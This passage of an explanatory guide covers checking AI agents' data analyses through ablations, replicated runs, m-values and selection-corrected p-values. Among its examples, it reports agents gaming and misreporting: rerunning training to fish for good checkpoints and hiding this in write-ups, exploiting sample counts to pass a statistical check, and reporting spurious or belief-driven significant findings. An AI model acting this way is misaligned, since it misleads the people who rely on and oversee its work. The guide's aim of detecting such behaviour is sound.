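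Stating what would change the decision is reasonable but untested. It gives the manager something specific to look for in the forty pages, so their length is less likely to sway her. If she can't think of anything that would change her decision, she can skip them.

Recording confidence before and after reading the explanation mainly measures the problem, and we don't know whether it also reduces overconfidence. The records become informative once the manager has them for many reports and knows how those reports turned out. Reading the explanation doesn't change whether a report's conclusion is right, so it can help only by making her better at telling right conclusions from wrong ones.

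Say she keeps a record of 50 reports, of which 30 prove right. These could be her average levels of confidence:

| | Right reports | Wrong reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing the results | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| After reading the explanation | 80% | 75% | 78% |

Since 60% of the reports were right, her confidence was about correct before she read the explanations and 18 points too high afterwards. The explanations raised her confidence equally for right and wrong reports. They would have been well worth reading if they had raised it to 80% for the right reports and lowered it to 30% for the wrong ones.

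## Testing whether each added component improves the answer

The manager cannot tell whether adjusting for the weather made the answer more accurate, however carefully she reads the forty pages. Someone has to run the analysis with and without the adjustment. Removing one component to see whether the result depends on it is called an *ablation*.

Components that sound sensible often fail this test. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked AI models for ideas to improve simple prediction programs, such as one that estimates New York taxi fares, and then tried each idea. Most of Claude Fable 5.1's ideas worked (88%), but only 62% of those from GPT-6 Astra did, and barely half of those from Kimi K3 (52%). The programs started near the middle of public leaderboards, so they had plenty of room to improve. (Each idea ran only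 once, so luck probably decided some of the close cases.)

### The procedure

1. Fix the score before running anything. For a sales forecast, it could be the average error in grinders per week. An estimate of what a price cut did has no outcome to score it against, but the analyst can plant one. She takes sales from a period when no prices changed, picks 20 shops at random, adds 3% to their sales, and sees how close each version of the analysis comes to 3%.
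2. Obtain the simplest defensible analysis. If two simple methods are plausible, use the more accurate one as the baseline. In the M5 competition, far more teams beat the "naive" forecast than beat exponential smoothing.
3. Add components one at a time, starting with the one most likely to help. Decide in advance how large an improvement has to be for a component to stay.
4. Score every version on held-out data. For a forecast, this means weeks later than the ones used to build it. When data are scarce, the analyst can forecast week 9 from weeks 1 to 8, then week 10 from weeks 1 to 9, and so on. Sixteen weeks give only eight such tests, which is enough to judge one or two components but not twelve. Data on similar products may help.
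5. Give the baseline the same budget. An analyst who spends a day tuning the elaborate model should spend a day tuning the simple one. The budget also includes computing time and the number of attempts.
6. Repeat runs to measure noise. Many AI methods give a different result each time, so the analyst needs to know how much an unchanged method varies. If repeats are expensive, she can run both versions on the same weeks and with the same *seed*, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Luck that affects both versions then largely cancels out.

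Here is how this might go for a forecast of grinder sales, with 26 held-out weeks:

| Version | Average error (grinders a week) | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past sales | 40 | | Baseline |
| Add the season | 31 | −9 | Keep |
| Add the weather | 30 | −1 | Drop |
| Add advertising instead of the weather | 26 | −5 | Keep |
| Switch to a neural network | 28 | +2 | Drop |

To see which changes could be luck, the analyst calculates the difference between two versions' errors in each week. If those differences have a standard deviation of 10, their average has a standard error of 10/√26, or about 2. She decided beforehand to keep only improvements of more than two standard errors, which means more than 4 grinders. The weather does not qualify. (If a bad week tends to follow a bad week, the real uncertainty is larger.)

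A looser rule, keeping any component that improves the score, would keep about six out of twelve components that do nothing. With the stricter rule, the chance of keeping at least one of the twelve is about 24%, if the tests are independent. Because useless components can still get through, it is worth setting aside a final batch of weeks that nobody uses until the choices are made.

### How noise can look like progress

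Suppose an agent trains the same model ten times without changing the method, and the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the ten runs will typically beat the average by 1.54 standard deviations, or about 0.77 points. If the agent reports its best run beside a single run of the baseline, the reader will see a gain of about 0.77 points on average, even if the method is no better than the baseline.

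Rerunning the winner exposes this, because a new run of the same method will on average score no better than the other nine. Comparing averages is safer. With eight runs of each method and a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/8), or 0.25 points. A gain of half a point is then two standard errors, which is barely distinguishable from chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size takes about 16 runs of each method.

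Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes a contest with this kind of protection. The company had 18 AI models look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. In earlier tests, agents had exploited the number of samples to get past the statistical check. This time, an agent claiming a record had to train its model eight times on seeds it couldn't change, and the average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand tries.

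Agents made progress under these rules. Claude Fable 5 reduced the number of steps from the baseline of 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600, although it used ingredients similar to ones already in the literature.

Noise still makes some of the contest's comparisons hard to interpret. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with Prime Intellect's own agent software and 2,974 with another company's. But two runs of the same model with the same software typically ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so the 44-step difference is weak evidence that the software helped.

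### InnovationEval

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, in which agents have no such rules to satisfy (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). InnovationEval tests whether an AI agent can discover a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced in January. A language model attempts a programming problem and receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt. The same model then uses the feedback to re-rate each piece of its original answer, and training moves it towards the choices it now rates higher. The more common method, GRPO, uses only a score for the whole attempt, often just pass or fail.

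GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each of them 3,000 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for 125 days, and cut off their internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and write up the results, and their method had to beat a strong existing baseline.

Epoch AI scored each agent by the share of the human method's gain that it achieved:

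(agent's score − baseline score) / (human method's score − baseline score)

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. In the original SDPO paper, the human method gained 7.6 points on programming problems. If the gain in InnovationEval were the same size, Sol's 15% would be 1.1 points.

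Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

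The write-ups also explained the agents' mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where an agent's reasoning showed that the agent had borrowed from it. Little in them was directly untrue, so a reader could have checked each statement and still been misled. An ablation would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the method scored about as well without the mechanism. Nobody measured how much the write-ups impressed readers, but they had features that can make work look rigorous.

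Knowing the answer helped less than one might expect. By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training:

- GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name.
- Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented another change as its main innovation, but that change contributed little to its score.
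- Fable 5, in a separate experiment, received the text of the paper. It still fell short of the original result.

Owen and Bye conclude that agents struggle to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them. Their evidence comes from one task, judged against one human method, and Fable 5 did far better in Prime Intellect's contest. That contest gave agents a quick, reliable score after each attempt and did not require a new idea. Either feature could explain the difference.

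### Testing the human method

SDPO has since had trouble with an ablation-style test. Hübotter and colleagues reported that it solved 48.8% of the competitive programming problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. They had improved the GRPO baseline and repeated the runs with three seeds. But they trained the model on all the problems and held back only half of the test cases that check each solution.

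Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, held back half of the problems instead. They trained three models with each method, using four seeds. The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, old problems with new test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
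| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

A program that passes half the test cases for a problem usually passes the other half too, so adding new cases for the same problem reveals little. Held-out data should be new in the same way as the data the method will be used on. For example, a chain that plans to open shops in new towns should hold out whole shops, because testing forecasts on more weeks from existing shops would be too easy.

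The length of training also mattered. SDPO was ahead on the training problems after 80 steps, roughly where the original comparison stopped, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps. A comparison with equal budgets can still favour one method if the budget is too small for the other.

Another test removed the feedback that SDPO was designed to use. On a benchmark of writing fast code for graphics chips, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a score of 26.3% with the feedback and 30.4% without it. The version without feedback did better with all three seeds. If the feedback made no difference, one version or the other would still win all three a quarter of the time, but there was no sign that the feedback helped.

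These results also make InnovationEval's scores harder to interpret. If it scored methods on problems the model had trained on, an agent could have found a method that worked better than SDPO on new problems and still scored lower.

### Whether longer reasoning and longer prompts help

An agent's analysis is usually elaborate in another way too, because the AI model may write thousands of words of reasoning before answering. This helps some models. Bansal and colleagues asked five models to predict how much each idea for a prediction program would change the program's score. They measured accuracy by *R*², which is 0 if the predictions have no linear relationship with the results and 1 if that relationship is perfect.

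| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The improvement was clearly more than noise for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5. Two weaker models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, gained little or nothing. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows had a smaller effect. It helped only Opus 5.5, and most of the changes were within the margin of error.

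More reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time without extended reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. Length may not have caused R1's errors, since a confused model may write more. When the researchers requested a particular length, R1's accuracy did not fall this way.

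In another of their tasks, which is closer to data analysis, models predicted students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their actual grades largely solved the problem. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic problems stayed high however long the models reasoned.

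These models are more than a year old, and Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning hurts today. Training can also change the effect. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised overthinking, the model did best with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, about 30 words. In a few trials from Prime Intellect's contest, with models such as Fable, the top three reasoning settings often gave similar results. Reasoning length is therefore worth testing like any other component, on the kind of question at hand.

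Forecasting makes such tests easy to score. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

More elaborate prompts have made little difference to the accuracy of AI forecasts. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a prompt that made models set out their reasoning in a fixed structure changed GPT-5's Brier score by about 0.001, improving it at one reasoning setting and worsening it at another. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found modest gains from a few short prompts but little or no effect overall. One complicated prompt, written by a forecaster with an outstanding record, made the forecasts less accurate.

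In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a more elaborate pipeline that made forecasts on related questions consistent with each other did improve accuracy. For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. In a version that left the models' written reasoning out of the prompts, the error on this check fell by 85%. The Brier score fell by 2.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1476, with a similar improvement for each of three seeds. The gain in accuracy was real, but much smaller than a reader would expect from the gain in consistency.

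Reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for an ablation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles from a forecasting prompt one at a time, in 1,303 comparisons, and measured how much the forecast and the written reasoning each changed. The two changes were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.215. An article's prominence in the explanation is therefore weak evidence of how much it influenced the forecast.

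### When an ablation misleads

Two components can account for the same effect. Suppose a sales forecast includes both a marker for December and the sales from the same week last year. Either one captures the Christmas rush, so removing only one barely changes the forecast. An analyst who concluded from this that both were useless and removed both would badly underestimate December sales.

Some components may also help only in combination. In Prime Intellect's contest, when Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it paired changes that were harmful alone and found some pairs that helped. A component's value can also change when other parts of the recipe change. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new addition made them useless. Opus 5 set a record by retesting a setting under a new recipe.

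Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since twelve components have 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations. A reasonable compromise is to add components one at a time, remove each in turn from the finished version, and then test pairs that are likely to overlap or depend on each other. Prime Intellect found that the stronger models did something similar, retesting the whole set after each addition and dropping whatever no longer helped.

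A component can also fail because of a poor implementation. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. It is worth checking that a promising component worked as intended before dropping it.

Safeguards against rare failures need a different test. Suppose a check looks for duplicated sales records, which appear in one week out of 50 and throw the forecast off by 500 grinders. There is a 59% chance that 26 held-out weeks contain no duplicates, in which case the check will seem worthless. But one error of 500 in 50 weeks adds an average of 10 grinders a week to the forecast error, twice as much as the advertising data removed. The analyst can test the check by duplicating some records on purpose, and then estimate from past data how often duplicates occur.

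## Finding out how the reported analysis was selected

Testing each component shows whether the agent's analysis needs it, but not why the agent reported that analysis rather than another. Suppose one agent fits a single model to the grinder data, finds a 4% rise in sales with a p-value of 0.03, and reports it. Another agent fits a hundred models and reports the same model because it has the lowest p-value. The two reports could be identical, with every sentence true, but only the first would be fair evidence that the price cut worked.

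Reports also leave out some of the choices behind the reported model. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) compared code with written reports for a question about football referees and red cards. They could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code from the reports alone, and 53% of those in human researchers' code. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were in the code but nowhere in the report. There is usually even less record of the models that an analyst tried and dropped.

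Anyone with an agent's model, prompt and files can run it again from the start, on the same data or on altered data. A person who has seen the results of a hundred models can't start again in this way, because they can't forget those results. Software can also record every command an agent gives, although someone has to keep the record. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) warns that analysts who work by prompting an AI assistant leave no auditable record by default.

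### Agents with opposing beliefs

Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou used such records to watch selection happen. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, published in July 2026, they chose four questions on which researchers disagree:

- how immigration affects public support for the welfare state
- whether coffee is good or bad for health
- whether social media harms teenagers' mental health
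- whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index

Each agent received a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the question and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Nobody told it to reach a particular result. It fitted ten models at a time for ten rounds, looking at the results after each round, and then chose one of the hundred models to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The researchers ran 20 agents on each side of each question, 160 in all.

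On all four questions, the agents' results leaned towards the beliefs they had been given. For immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams from Breznau's experiment whose views were on record. Each team estimated how much support for welfare programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The average estimates of agents given pro- and anti-immigration beliefs differed by 2.0 points, which is 72% of the human gap when calculated from unrounded figures.

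The agents on the two sides still ended up 0.8 points apart on null data, where shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years had removed any real effect.

The logs show two ways beliefs affected the results. The first was exploration. In round 1, the two sides got nearly the same estimates, but the gap grew as each side chose what to try next. Two agents, for example, found almost the same negative link between immigration and support for welfare, and responded in different but defensible ways. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and planned new models to remove them.

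The second was selection. At the end, agents tended to report a model that suited their belief better than their average model in round 10 did. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions, so requiring agents to report the average of everything they tried would remove only part of the bias.

### What reviewers could see

Reviewers passed most of the analyses. After one AI agent repaired errors in the statistics, a different AI model looked for mistakes serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), with no significant difference between the two sides. People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. At least two of the three passed 31 analyses (78%).

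The human reviewers often disagreed. Miao and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average for pairs of human reviewers was 0.30, which implies that two reviewers agreed on roughly 60% of the analyses on average. Reviewers passed an average of 69% of analyses, and two reviewers who each passed that share at random would agree on about 57%. The AC1 formula uses a lower figure for chance agreement than this when most analyses pass. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, an AC1 of 0.52.

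One reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that an analysis is sound. It is no evidence about how the analysis was selected, because the reviewers saw only a summary of the reported model, with about as much detail as a published paper gives.

Reading the whole log catches more. Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor check every command and output. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses by agents openly encouraged to search for supporting results, and 21% of those by agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. But the first group supported the hypothesis more often, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset, and a difference remained among the analyses that passed the audit.

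The effect of stated beliefs may not hold for newer models. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration experiment after correcting some mismatched records in the data. With the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of 37 agents reported a significant effect in the direction of their belief, but none did with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

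### How unusual the reported result is

A log shows what one agent tried, but an agent with a strong belief may never try the analyses that would contradict it. Miao, Pritchard and Zou therefore compare a reported result with analyses from many agents that hold different beliefs. Their *m-value* is the probability that an analysis path without major errors, drawn at random from a stated collection of such paths, gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. The usual version counts both directions:

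m = 2 × the smaller of (share of paths at or below the reported result) and (share of paths at or above it)

Suppose the manager collects 200 acceptable analyses of the price cut, and 3 of them put the rise in sales at 4% or more. If she decided in advance to look only for unusually high estimates, m is 3/200, or 0.015. The two-sided version gives 0.03. Few analyses of these data, then, give an estimate that high. If the 200 analyses were independent, the 0.015 would have a standard error of about 0.009. The real uncertainty is larger, because analyses from the same run resemble one another.

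An m-value is based on running different analyses on the same data, whereas a p-value is based on hypothetical new data analyzed the same way. A low m-value is a warning sign that the result depends on an unusual analysis, unlike a low p-value, which is evidence for an effect.

The warning can be false, since the three agents that got 4% might be the only ones that detected a flaw in the sales records. A high m-value can also mislead, because 200 analyses may all share a mistake, just as the nine methods that Imbens and Xu tested shared an assumption.

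Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 estimates by the human teams in the immigration study. If the teams had picked their analyses at random from the agents' collection, 5% of the estimates would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and it was 40% among the teams' statistically significant estimates, compared with 17% among the agents'. The researchers see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting, which is plausible. But about a fifth of the human estimates came from types of model that no agent had tried, so some may look extreme only because the agents' collection was too narrow.

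### Who decides which analyses count

The m-value depends largely on which 200 analyses are in the collection. If the agent's producer added 100 small variations on the 4% model, 103 of 300 analyses would reach 4%, and the one-sided m-value would rise from 0.015 to 0.34, even though the data and the reported result stayed the same. Gunsilius and colleagues similarly point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views would make extreme anti-immigration results look ordinary. If newer models ignore the beliefs they are given, assigning beliefs may no longer produce much variety.

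Switching to a different company's model and software made less difference. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection this way, the m-values of the human estimates came out in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93).

A list of permitted choices, fixed in advance, would prevent this kind of padding, but it would also miss some of the choices agents make. Bertran and colleagues used a list of 21 types to sort their agents' decisions, and in one set of 207 analyses, a third of the 1,120 decisions fit none of them. Balaji and colleagues instead build the list from code that agents have written and leave doubtful cases to a person. Their software shows which choices differ between analyses but hides whether each option would raise or lower the result.

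Hiding the results in this way is worth copying. The manager could ask a colleague who knows the shops, but has not seen any estimates, to cross out the choices that make no sense. The colleague might accept leaving out shops that closed for repairs and reject leaving out the first week of the trial. If the manager did this herself after seeing the estimates, she could easily find good reasons to reject the analyses whose results she disliked.

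### Significant findings where there is nothing to find

In November 2026, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich measured how often agents report a significant result when there is no effect, which an m-value does not show. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, nine outcomes such as earnings and health, and follow-ups after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and invited them to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants.

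| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Of those, openings that gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% |

Nine outcomes and two dates make 18 tests before anyone looks at subgroups. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 60% of the time, and testing subgroups would make that more likely.

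The request encouraged a search, so these figures don't measure what agents do when someone asks a narrow question. But many managers probably ask for the most interesting finding. Agents also had instructions to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was, and the two Claude models usually gave a reason for doubt at the start of their reports.

The same agent can behave very differently on another task. GPT-6-Luna ignored the beliefs it was given about immigration, but it found a significant result in nearly every dataset that contained no effect. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), even telling agents to look for supporting results barely changed their estimates.

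Claude Sonnet 5.5 was just as inconsistent. It reported significant findings in 74% of the trials with no effect, but it behaved differently when Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a well-known study of New Jersey's minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. There, it was no more likely to choose an analysis when the result looked good, and in one run it wrote, "I did not lead with the most statistically compelling result". It named the original study's authors in 19% of its sessions, so it may have recognised the data, but it behaved the same way after the researchers disguised the data. An agent's good record on one task is therefore a poor reason to skip the check on the next.

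### Correcting the p-value by running the agent again

Gunsilius and colleagues also worked out how to correct a p-value for an agent's selection. Suppose the price cut had no effect. For an analysis chosen in advance, the p-value would be 0.03 or less in 3% of datasets, and in general it would be *u* or less with probability *u*. But the manager sees the analysis only when the agent selects it, so she needs the probability of such a low p-value among the datasets where that happens. By Bayes' rule, this is

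P(p ≤ *u* | selected) = P(p ≤ *u*) × P(selected | p ≤ *u*) / P(selected) = *u* × λ

Here λ, the *selection multiplier*, is the chance that the agent selects the analysis when its p-value is *u* or less, divided by the chance that it selects the analysis overall.

If this analysis were run on 10,000 datasets with no effect, it would give a p-value of 0.03 or less in 300 of them. The agent might select the analysis for 1,000 of the 10,000 datasets (10%), but for 72 of the 300 with a p-value that low (24%). The multiplier λ is then 24% / 10% = 2.4. Of the 1,000 reports that reach the manager, 72 have a p-value of 0.03 or less, so the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.4, or about 0.07. If the agent selected the analysis equally often whatever the result, λ would be 1 and the p-value would need no correction.

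To estimate λ, the researchers do the following:

1. They draw many random subsamples of the data, each much smaller than the original.
2. They run the agent's saved code on each one and sort the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one and those where it is higher.
3. They run the agent again from the beginning on subsamples of both kinds, with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

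In one test, the researchers asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding on immigration and welfare. The agent tried six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". That estimate had a p-value of 0.0123. The researchers then ran the agent on 1,000 subsamples, each with 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 subsamples where the result looked at least as good, and in 32 of the other 500. This gives a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.0299, which is still significant.

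The m-value of the same result was 0.23, so it was quite ordinary among the 811 analyses that agents had tried on these data. The two measures are worth having separately because an agent can still have picked an ordinary result for its p-value.

In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5%, but it also missed some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in about half of the trials, while a test of employment chosen in advance detected one in 79%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the detection rates were 88% and 99%.

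### What the correction assumes and costs

The main assumption is that selection is stable. As the samples grow, the multiplier from the subsamples must approach the multiplier for the full dataset, or at least not fall below it. This can fail if an agent changes its analysis because of a modest pattern that is detectable with 2,000 people but too weak to distinguish from noise with 200. The replays would then never show the agent reacting to the pattern, and running more of them would only estimate the wrong multiplier more precisely.

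The method also requires that the p-value would have been valid if the analysis had been chosen in advance, that the agent describes its analysis accurately, and that it chooses that analysis reasonably often. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna never chose its original analysis again, so the researchers could not estimate the multiplier.

Running the agent again shows how the reported analysis was selected only if nobody revised the prompt after seeing results. If the manager replied "try it without the closed shops", she helped select the analysis, and the new runs do not reproduce her part.

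Replays are also expensive. The researchers used 240 to 640 for each simulated trial and 3,000 for the minimum-wage study. Miao and colleagues report that one run costs $1.68 and takes 15 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 replays would cost $1,680 and take 250 hours of agent time, though many could run at once. That is reasonable for an analysis of a drug trial or a national policy, but probably not for an analysis of a coffee grinder's price.

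### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Many agents notice the problem and try to correct for it themselves, usually by counting the tests they have run and applying a Bonferroni or Holm correction. Either correction multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of tests. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay correction raised it only to 0.053.

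The number of tests depends on the data. On random subsamples of the restaurants in the study, the same agent with the same prompt counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had been different, and the replays found 129 of those. The agent's list of 26 was therefore too short for a valid correction, although correcting for only those 26 already left the finding no longer statistically significant.

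Agents also apply these corrections unevenly. In the trials with no effect, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings, while the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. But no agent gave the corrected figure as its main p-value, and at most a quarter of the reports mentioned it in the opening, so a manager who read only the first paragraph would usually have missed it.

A model's own corrections can also hide real effects. In 49 simulated trials where the programme did raise employment, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time. Its own corrections left 30 of the 49 findings significant, while a correction for how it selected that analysis left 39 significant. In nine of the runs it made no correction, so whether a finding counted as significant depended partly on whether the model happened to make one.

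### What to ask the producer for

The manager should first ask for the full logs, because nobody can recreate them later. The logs should include every prompt, command and result from every session, including abandoned ones, because a producer who ran ten sessions could otherwise send only the log of the one that looks best. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts alongside their code and data, which makes sense given how much a prompt can change the conclusion.

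Someone with the logs can count the analysis paths and list all their estimates. The count should come from the logged commands rather than the agent's own summary. If the agent fitted 100 models and 6 were significant, that is about what chance would produce. The count of paths is a minimum because it leaves out whatever the agent would have tried if the early results had been different.

The manager can next replay the agent's search. The subsampling method suits large datasets better than a trial with 40 shops, because each subsample would contain only a handful of shops. For the grinder, she can instead deal the slips of paper to the shops again, 19 times, and have the agent redo its whole search each time with the original prompt. If none of the 19 searches produces a p-value as low as the one the agent reported for the real data, the p-value for the whole procedure is 1/20, or 0.05.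 At $1.68 a run, this would cost about $32.

A fresh sample is better still, when the manager can get one. Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' saved code on new simulated data, without letting the agents choose again. When the programme had no effect, the code gave significant results 4% to 6% of the time, as it should. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 points, the code detected an effect 68% of the time, compared with about half the time for the replay correction. The new samples were as large as the originals. With smaller samples, the code would detect an effect less often.

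For the grinder, that means running another eight-week trial with a new random draw of shops. The agent's producer hands over the final code before the trial starts, and a colleague runs it once when the trial ends. The manager should agree beforehand to accept the result, because repeating the trial until it succeeds would be another form of selection.

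## Checking that the conclusion follows from the results

Suppose the estimated rise in grinder sales in the second trial is 3%, give or take 2 points. Nobody searched for this estimate, but the agent still has to draw a conclusion from it. It could write that the price cut worked, because the estimate is significantly above zero. It could also write that the trial was inconclusive, because the true rise may be less than the 2% the chain needs to make up for the lower price.

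Alizadeh and colleagues call the choices that produce estimates the *design layer* of an analysis, and the step from estimates to a conclusion the *verdict layer*. In their experiment, one instruction reversed most of an agent's conclusions but barely changed its estimates.

### Same estimates, different verdicts

The researchers gave two agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), the question that Breznau's 73 teams had answered, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times, each time writing a plan, carrying it out, and choosing a verdict of "support", "lack of support" or "not testable". Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359.

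The two agents' estimates were close to those of 20 human teams. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. On jobs, unemployment and income differences, neither agent's estimates differed significantly from the humans'. Both agents' estimates did differ on an index combining several outcomes, perhaps because the agents built it from a more uniform set of survey questions than the humans did.

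The researchers then changed the prompt in two ways. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support left the average estimate almost the same. Verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. An instruction to seek support for the hypothesis had a much larger effect on one agent:

| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly negative | Runs concluding "support" |
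|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to seek support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to seek support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Twenty runs are too few to rule out a modest shift in Claude Code's estimates, but a shift that small would not explain the jump in its verdicts from 10% to 90%.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to plans that had no rule for reaching a verdict. Claude Code specified in advance what would count as support in 11 of 20 plans under the neutral prompt, but in only 8 of 20 under the instruction. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule under the instruction concluded "support".

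This can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 runs supported the hypothesis in total, at least 6 of the 8 runs that had a rule must have supported it too, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. The agent wrote those rules after receiving the instruction, and it did not always follow them. In one run it adopted a new rule after seeing that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the right direction. A manager should therefore write and apply the rule herself.

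### Why stated beliefs mattered in another experiment

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, stated beliefs did shift agents' estimates on the same question. The choice of models may be one reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both showed the effect, but they are older than the models Alizadeh and colleagues used, and Gunsilius and colleagues did not find the effect with newer models.

The *Garden* agents could also change their approach after each of their ten rounds. Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents less room to do this by telling them to finish the plan before running any analysis and then to follow it.

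The *Garden* figures came from the one result that each agent had to pick, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, so a biased pick would have had little effect on their figures. They also compared one belief with no belief, which would probably produce a smaller difference than two opposing beliefs would. Freedom to choose which quantity to estimate seems less important, because the *Garden* gap persisted when the researchers specified the exact quantity in advance.

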